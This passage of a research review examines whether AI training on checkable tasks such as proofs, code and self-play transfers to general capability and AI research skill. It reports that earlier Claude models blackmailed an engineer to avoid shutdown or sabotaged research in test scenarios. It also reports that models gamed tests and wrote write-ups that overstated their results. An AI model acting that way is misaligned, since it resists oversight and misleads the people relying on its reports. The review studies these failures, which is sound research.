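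Zhao and colleagues compare Absolute Zero with six models that other teams had trained on programming problems chosen by people. Those models' mathematics scores rose by an average of only 0.65 points, but four of the six had started from the instruction-tuned model and had less room to improve. The two that started from the 7-billion-parameter coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero gained 15.2 points from the same coder model, so the kind of exercise also seems to matter.

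Variety among the exercises accounts for part of the gain. When the 7-billion-parameter base model was trained only to predict a program's output, it scored 32.0 in mathematics instead of 38.4. Training the model to write better exercises mattered less. A version that learned only from solving them still scored 36.0, achieving 78% of the full gain.

Each model had only one attempt per question in these tests, so they cannot separate new ability from elicitation.

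### Self-play on software bugs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, argue that a loop like Absolute Zero's offers a limited amount to learn. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might master every detail of Python but would never gain the knowledge contained in real software projects. They therefore trained a model on real projects by having it break the code and then repair it.

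The method, Self-play SWE-RL, uses one model with 32 billion parameters in two roles. In the first role, it explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and introduces a bug. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. A program then checks the result. Tests that used to pass must now fail, and every file the model changed must contribute to the failure. In the second role, the model sees the broken project and the tests that the first role had weakened, and has to make everything pass. If it fails, its failed repair can become a new bug for it to fix. If the model repairs a bug in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the reward for having created the bug is

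*r* = 1 − 1.8*s*  for 0 < *s* < 1

and −0.8 if the model always or never repairs it. An invalid bug earns −1. A bug that the model repairs a quarter of the time earns 0.55, while one that it repairs half the time earns only 0.1.

Self-play training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model outscored a copy trained on the same projects with bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and the self-play tasks did not, so the skill carried over to a different task format. This is still near transfer, because both the training and the benchmarks involve repairing software.

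### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The loops described so far change a model's weights. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the weights stay fixed and an agent rewrites the program around the model, which includes the model's instructions, its tools and the order of its steps. The name comes from the Gödel machine, an older theoretical proposal for a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark.

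The first agent could do little more than run commands and edit whole files. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own attempts, proposes one new feature and adds it to its code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. After 80 steps, the best agent could view a file by line numbers, replace a short piece of text, make several attempts at a problem and use another model to choose the best one.

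The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems used to choose among agents, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The gap between 38.0% and 30.7% shows how selecting the best of many agents can inflate a result. The SWE-bench score may be inflated in the same way, since it comes from problems that also helped select the agent.

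Zhang, Hu and colleagues then moved the finished agents to other models and tasks.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent developed on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, 89% as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, perhaps because most Polyglot exercises involve a single file and don't require the tools that larger projects do. An agent developed only on Python exercises did about as well in other programming languages as one developed on all the languages.

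Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5 points with no change to its weights. It must already have been able to solve many of these problems, but the first agent's crude tools hindered it. In that sense, the whole method is a search for better ways to elicit abilities the model already has.

### Changes to weights and changes to tooling

The systems in this section differ in what their loops change, and this limits where a gain can appear.

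| System | What the loop changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | The prover's weights | Lean, and the model that writes practice variants |
| Bailey and colleagues' prover | The weights of the Solver and Conjecturer | Lean, the target problems and the Guide |
| Absolute Zero | The model's weights | Python and the three types of exercise |
| Self-play SWE-RL | The model's weights | The collection of software projects |
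| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools, instructions and workflow | The model's weights and the rules of the search |

Training on proofs or bugs changes weights that the model uses for every task, while a change to the surrounding program has an effect only when that program is running. The Darwin Gödel Machine left Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself unchanged, so it makes no difference to someone who asks that model about a contract. Its tools can help outside programming only if people use them there, and an editor that replaces lines of code has few uses in medicine.

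Developers can attach better tooling to a new model immediately, as the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet show, whereas gains in weights stay with the model that was trained. Changes to tooling also leave the model's other abilities intact, while the Lean provers lost instruction-following ability. And since editing an agent is a programming task, a better coding agent may be better at producing its successor. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, progress slowed sooner than when each agent modified itself.

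Several later systems extend this approach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which creates new tools while working on a problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the rules for choosing which agent to modify. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, with gains across different domains. Such gains would be stronger evidence of general capability than higher scores in software alone, unless the agents had simply practised in each domain.

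### How the loops break down

A loop reinforces whatever its verifier accepts. Ganguly and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to exploit the test program instead of writing correct code. Wei and colleagues' precautions against this include restoring the original test files before marking a repair, so that editing the tests has no effect, and deleting the project's version history, where the model could look up the correct code. Lean's proof checker is harder to exploit, but badly translated problems can still waste effort. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 automatically translated problems and discarded about a third because another model classified them as unprovable due to translation errors.

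A second difficulty is keeping the tasks hard enough. When Bailey and colleagues left the Conjecturer untrained, the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it produced and had little left to practise on. Wei and colleagues similarly found that a model trained only to repair bugs saved from an earlier run improved less than one that kept creating new bugs.

Rewarding difficulty does not solve this, because a problem can be hard and still teach nothing useful. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer began earning its reward with long, convoluted statements. Over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that or the other", compared with under 10% of the target problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The Solver had more problems to learn from but solved fewer of the targets. The fitted limit fell from 67.1%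 to 65.5%, which is a small difference because the fits vary by about 1.1%. When they also removed the link to unsolved problems, the damage was much greater, and the invented problems gave no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning.

In software, the tasks tended to be trivial. When Wei and colleagues simply asked their model to introduce a bug, it made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and combining deletions with reversals of past changes from the project's history worked best. Rewarding the model for bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference, perhaps because a success rate gives so little information about what made a bug hard.

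*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) models the problem as a network of theorems, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected and the Conjecturer moves through it at random from theorems already proved, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. In practice, Conjecturers drift toward artificially complex theorems, so Chen and Li propose a measure of the theorems' variety and a method that increases it. Bailey and colleagues relied on human judgement for the same purpose. They read the problems from a long trial run and based the Guide's instructions on the flaws they found. Even with a perfect proof checker, people still had to decide what made a theorem worth proving.

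The system that solves the problems can also lose variety. When trained with CISPO, a widely used method, Bailey and colleagues' Solver soon gave nearly the same answer every time. It then solved each problem either always or never. Neither result gives the Conjecturer any reward, so the Conjecturer stopped learning too, and the combined system did no better than CISPO alone. Their preferred method avoids this by training the Solver only on correct proofs of problems it solves at most half the time. Goedel-Prover-V2 dealt with the same problem by averaging the weights of different models.

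The Darwin Gödel Machine preserves variety more literally, by keeping every working agent in an archive. Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored lower than its parent, but later descendants outscored both. A variant of the system that always modified the latest agent did worse, because one bad change made every later improvement harder.

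## What the leading models of 2026 show about transfer

Most of the experiments so far used small open models. The strongest models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are far more capable, but their developers keep most training details secret. Outsiders can't compare a leading model with a copy trained differently, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as which scores rise together and what training the companies pay for, and on a few experiments that the companies have published.

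### Why scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. The research group Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 17 benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and about 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

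Because scores on different benchmarks are so closely correlated, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model has been run on every benchmark, so the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models that have been run on more than one. Good results on harder benchmarks raise a model's score more. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

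To find out how much of the variation a single number can capture, researchers often use principal component analysis. They first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component, and if all its weights are positive, researchers usually interpret it as a general factor. In the simple case where every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the total variance is

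*share* = [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard, with the first principal component explaining 79.4% of the variance in scores. That share would be about 8% (1/12) if the benchmarks were unrelated, and about 81% if every pair had a correlation of 0.79. Other analyses have also found a large general factor, including Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

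| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at several reasoning settings) | 12 | 79.4% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |

Epoch AI's lower figure may reflect a wider range of tests, including some on video and operating a computer. In people, the first component of a set of cognitive tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer.

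None of these figures measures transfer. Suppose a company improves its models' mathematics and legal knowledge every year using separate data, and neither kind of training helps with the other subject. Its later models will still be better at both. If release date accounts for half the variance in each score and nothing else connects them, the two scores will have a correlation of √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5, even though the transfer ratio is zero.

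Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts. Release date explained about half the variation in the general factor. After the adjustment, the factor accounted for 59.6% of the variance the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%. (These figures come from a three-factor model, so they are not comparable with the 79.4% above.) Much of the general factor therefore comes from something other than release date.

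Transfer could explain why scores in different subjects rise together, but models released in the same month can also share other advantages. A company with more money and computing power can improve its model in every subject at once. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers train them with known benchmarks in mind. Letting a model reason for longer can also raise many of its scores.

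Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

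In Epoch AI's analysis of the remaining variation, a second component combined strength at operating computers and doing office tasks with weakness at video and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on software agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world, though the second component was barely larger than random data would produce.

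Zhu found that three factors predicted a model's scores on benchmarks of paid work slightly better than one did, another sign that one number is not enough. Using three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the variance is 1. The advantage held for the prediction methods that worked best but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

Krakauer reports a larger change on four benchmarks, where the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. This might mean that reinforcement learning made models more specialised, but the later figure comes from only four models. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance.

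### Uneven abilities

Models can have large weaknesses even when their scores in different areas correlate strongly, because a correlation depends only on how the models compare with one another. If three models score 95, 90 and 85 in mathematics and 30, 25 and 20 in business planning, the correlation is perfect, but all three are much worse at planning.

The leading models are uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score when that tier appeared in July 2025 was about 5%. Yet a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, often gives a wrong answer when it does not know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) that, of the factual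 questions the model did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 59% and declined to answer the rest.

These results come from two different models, but GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities are uneven even when it is considered alone. It tended to guess, yet Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models and found it strong in science, so the guessing was not part of a general weakness.

Training with a verifier could encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was right more than half the time. OpenAI has not published the rewards it uses, so this is only one possible cause. In *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute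 (AISI) also lists training that rewards confident claims as a possible cause of such errors.

Successive Claude models show a more lasting imbalance. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general index with its indices for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than expected from their general index, and worse in mathematics. In two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics index was within 1 point of the general index, so the gap in mathematics may be closing.

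If skill in software engineering transferred fully to mathematics, the gap should not have lasted so long. Partial transfer is still possible, because the indices compare Claude with other language models, and Anthropic's competitors may have trained more on mathematics. The gap may have narrowed because Anthropic added mathematics training, or because gains from other work began to transfer to mathematics.

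Evidence about work that no program can check is harder to find. For the AISI report, which predates the models above, AISI interviewed experts about what still prevented AI from automating most cognitive work. They said that models performed at expert level in some checkable areas, such as mathematics and programming, but lagged elsewhere. A strategic decision, for example, may take years to show results, and even then it is hard to tell what caused them. Most of the experts believed that larger language models could eventually automate most cognitive work, so general scepticism about these models does not explain their answers.

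AISI suggested that winning an essay prize with human judges would be a sign of progress. GDPval, a benchmark in Zhu's data from July 2026, is closer to that kind of work than a mathematics test is. Its tasks are modelled on paid professional work, and the leaderboard rates models on an Elo scale, as in chess. Zhu's four benchmarks of paid work, including GDPval, correlate with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, so models that lead in checkable subjects tend to lead in professional tasks too. The correlation cannot show whether even the best models do the work well enough, or whether practice in the checkable subjects helped.

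### The market for training environments

AI companies pay other firms to build training environments, which are simulated settings with tasks for a model and a way to score its work. One might teach a model to use a web browser, another to build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that this spending shows that models generalise poorly. People do not have to rehearse with every piece of software they might use. If models could soon learn on the job as people do, companies would have little reason to teach them these skills in advance.

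Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the spending to the building of expert systems in earlier decades, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. Developers now pay doctors and scientists to write questions and example answers that target particular abilities, and Millidge estimates the cost in the billions of dollars. Millidge takes the need for so much tailored material as a sign that models still lack an essential part of learning.

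One reply, which Patel discusses, is that teaching a skill once during training costs less than having every copy of the model learn it again for every customer. Buying an environment can make sense even when transfer is strong, so a purchase shows only that transfer is incomplete. Suppose practice in other occupations would raise a model's accounting score by 6 points, and adding an accounting environment would bring the gain to 10. The company will buy the environment if the last 4 points are worth more than the environment's price.

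Patel accepts this argument for common tools such as browsers, but thinks much of a job is specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. But another laboratory may prepare its slides differently, and each job includes many other small tasks like this. Building a separate training process for each task would not be worth the expense, whereas a human employee learns them from experience and a colleague's comments.

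This is a good argument that models need to learn on the job, but the environments are weak evidence that they cannot. Even if models could, companies would want to teach them to use browsers and spreadsheets in advance, because so many customers need those skills.

Patel also considers the view that companies are training models on checkable tasks to build an automated AI researcher, which would then find a better way to learn. Patel asks why, in that case, they teach models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, and infers that they must expect to have to train such skills one by one. But companies also need income in the meantime, and consultants are potential customers, so a company could buy a slide-making environment whether it expects to train skills one by one or to automate AI research.

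Epoch AI considers the spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than its second component is, but accepts that companies could buy specialised data and still see a lot of transfer. They might buy many different environments partly to increase transfer, since variety produced broader skill in the Procgen and GameSmith experiments.

A more direct test would check whether scores on a benchmark of some unusual ability rise with general capability. Epoch AI points out two difficulties. Outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot tell which abilities are unusual for it. Benchmarks that leading models fail also attract more attention, which would make transfer look weaker than it is. A developer could avoid the first difficulty by training a model on every occupation but one and testing it on the one left out.

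Epoch AI expects broad progress to continue even if each improvement has to be paid for separately, but only as long as investment continues.

### How character training spreads

Anthropic has published detailed experiments on transfer in its own models, but they concern character (how a model tends to behave) rather than ability. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure of earlier Claude models. When acting as agents in fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

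They attribute this partly to a lack of transfer. Nearly all of Claude's training in good behaviour had consisted of conversations. That training had worked well in conversations but carried over less well when the model could use tools and act on its own.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved in the three scenarios. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

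| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same approach with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

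In the examples in the last row, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. These examples are much less like the test than the others, but training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on them also did best in a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test but did not improve results in separate audits.

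Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had the same problem. Its training included dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

These results could fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory if the element shared by giving advice and facing a dilemma is the reasoning about why an action is wrong. The quality of the examples also mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. The comparison between advice and dilemmas therefore does not isolate the effect of distance from the test, because the two sets of answers were also prepared differently.

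Training also transferred when the material contained no example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well. A large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not fully understand why these methods work, and they ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models.

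A model's earlier training can also affect how it generalises from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents describing different values, then fine-tuned both on the same examples. The models generalised to different values. A transfer ratio may therefore depend on the model's earlier training as much as on the task it practises.

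Fixes for a specific failure can transfer within that type of behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is nearer transfer than the step from advice to action, because the tests still concerned the failure the training targeted.

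Such successes may not be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, and says alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's remark is a general assessment, not an experimental result, but it dates from December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues described their methods. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also tried several approaches that barely worked outside the training examples.

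Character may transfer more easily than skill, because a model trained on millions of stories and arguments about ethics has already learned what honest behaviour looks like. Training it to behave that way may mostly elicit what it learned rather than teach it something new.

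## From coding skill to research judgement

Even without broad transfer, a narrow loop could lead to general capability by producing an AI that can do AI research and build a more general successor. Training loops on code provide part of the necessary skill, since much of AI research is programming. The rest of the research is mostly deciding what to try.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company, from catching problems in a training run to deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, reduces all this work to two skills in the forecasting model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). One is coding, which determines how fast a company can carry out experiments. The other is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions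 and experiments and learning from the results.

In the model, an Automated Coder is an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researcher's taste, so it can do all of the company's AI research. The time between the two depends partly on how good the Automated Coder's taste starts out and how quickly taste improves.

### The feedback equation

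The AI Futures Model calculates research effort, *R*, by multiplying research taste by the rate at which a company gets through experiments. Effort raises software efficiency, *S*, which measures how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, *S* doubles. The proportional growth rate of *S* is

(d*S*/d*t*) / *S* = *k* · *R* / *S*ᵝ

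where *k* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If *β* is 1, a company that has doubled its software efficiency needs twice as much effort to keep *S* growing at the same rate.

A single boost to effort therefore speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose better coding tools double *R* once and nothing else changes. Software efficiency grows twice as fast at first, but if *β* is 1, growth returns to its old rate by the time *S* has doubled. Progress keeps accelerating only if effort keeps rising as the software improves.

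Effort might do so because better software makes better AI researchers. If the supply of chips is fixed and effort grows as *S*ᵐ, the growth rate is proportional to *S*ᵐ⁻ᵝ. Each doubling of *S* then takes 2ᵝ⁻ᵐ times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *m* is greater than *β*. The table shows three cases in which *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *m* | Change in effort when *S* doubles | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
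|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 10.4 months (13% shorter) | 3.4 months |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 13.8 months (15% longer) | 42 months |

So a small difference in *m* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. The calculation leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would help in all three cases, and the limits to how good software can get. The AI Futures Project says it based only some of the model's parameters on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. In its simulations, some takeoffs last only months after the first SAR, while others stall until the company gets more computing power.

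### Why faster coding runs into a limit

An experiment in AI research usually means training or testing a model, which requires chips as well as code. Suppose a company has enough chips to run ten experiments a week, but its programmers can prepare only five. Doubling the programmers' speed doubles the number of experiments, but any further increase adds none because the chips are already fully used. In practice the limit is less abrupt, because the company can turn to research that needs fewer chips, but each further improvement in coding still helps less than the last.

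Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate how much AI's help with coding has increased researchers' output. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI gave them no help with the other half. In a standard economic model of production, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result barely depends on assumptions about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

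The pace of research rises by less, because it also depends on chips. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

*speed-up* = (*increase in labour*)^0.55 × (*increase in computing power*)^0.45

With no extra chips, 2.8 times as much labour makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take 3.5 times as much labour, or about 12 times as much code if AI helped only with coding.

Eight times as much code may also be less than eight times as valuable. In an earlier METR trial, programmers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for each task. Kwa's estimate of the increase in a researcher's output falls to a factor of about 2 after adjusting for this and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. AI also makes it easy to write programs nobody would have bothered to write before, such as an elaborate diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settles on a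 factor of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

Better research taste has an advantage over faster coding here because it raises the value of each experiment. A researcher who learns as much from five experiments as others do from ten has in effect doubled their supply of chips. This is why the AI Futures Project expects taste rather than coding to drive any rapid acceleration.

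### Inventing a training method

The most demanding published test of AI research ability requires a model to do a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a better way to train language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The method comes from a recent paper that neither Sol nor Fable had seen.

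On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong existing baseline. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when methods were compared at similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. According to Owen's full report (2026), Fable 5's method achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method is useless. Both models had noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company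 that relied on such reports would need people to check every result, so it would save less time.

Models also struggled when the idea was available to them. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the paper in their training data. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Research taste includes judging whether a few bad results mean that the idea is wrong or only that the code or settings are.

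The test covers a single invention and sets a high standard, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded. Many human projects produce no useful new method, and a randomly chosen researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short.

Agents did poorly on open-ended questions too. CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, had agents work on two unpublished research questions and asked the original researchers to grade the resulting papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes this evaluation as a test of companies' claims about self-improvement. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers.

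### Choosing what to work on

Other tests isolate the choice of project. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research for *TASTE* and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and said how confident they were. Baig and colleagues used the most confident judgements to make 92 pairs of proposals. The model being tested has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

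The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Random guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, they scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

TASTE measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which proposal would work. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a study in which experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than human ideas. When researchers carried the ideas out, the models' advantage disappeared. A good test of taste should therefore measure the results of carrying out the chosen proposal.

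Kanke's own experiment did this on a small scale. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, and each proposed five cheap follow-up experiments for every paper, once working alone and once as a team. They also ranked the experiments and predicted the results. Two other AI agents carried out the experiments, whatever their rank, and a panel of three models judged the results.

Of the 415 experiments the models proposed, the judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. For one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same experiment first, both alone and in teams.

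The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. A model's top choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the first experiment the model had written down. Because models also judged the results, their blind spots could have skewed Kanke's figures.

Kanke also found that an experiment can run correctly but provide little useful evidence. Experiments proposed by GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, were sound as often as those proposed by GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave informative evidence about the question, compared with 74% of Sol's. The same agents carried out both models' proposals, so the difference came from the experiments' design, not the coding.

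*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with researchers' later work. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on papers available in 2025, and the benchmark matched the proposals with papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely the same specific approaches. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that these ideas were generally not good approaches that researchers had overlooked.

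### Better results on fixed problems

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and set a way to score progress. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight difficult AI research problems. The model designs each experiment and uses the results to plan the next one. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison.

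Sherburn measures taste by how much computing power a model needs to reach a human expert's score. A model that needs half as much as the expert has twice the expert's taste. The human standard was demanding, because Sherburn used the best attempt at each problem from 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 still beat it by a factor of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small, but Opus 5.5 was evidently at least as good as the experts at this part of research.

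Agents have also done well in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. In the study of ten alignment failures described earlier, Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers'. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

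The task suited the agents because each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the benchmarks then showed whether it had worked. Under these conditions, an agent can try many methods and keep the best, even if it is not good at predicting which will succeed. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues that people can delegate such tasks to AI but still have to decide which metrics are worth improving. Many AI safety questions have no such metric yet, such as whether a safety method will still work on a more capable model.

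OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents its researchers use completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The lower figure is for a kind of coding, so these figures don't show a simple divide between coding and judgement. Code that serves models has to be fast and reliable while many people use it, which may be harder to test than whether a short program gives the right answer. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they chose more ambitious ones as the agents improved, the rise from 23% to 46% would understate the progress.

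### METR's estimate of acceleration

Models did badly on several of these tests, but AI already seems to be speeding up research a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this at a single company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

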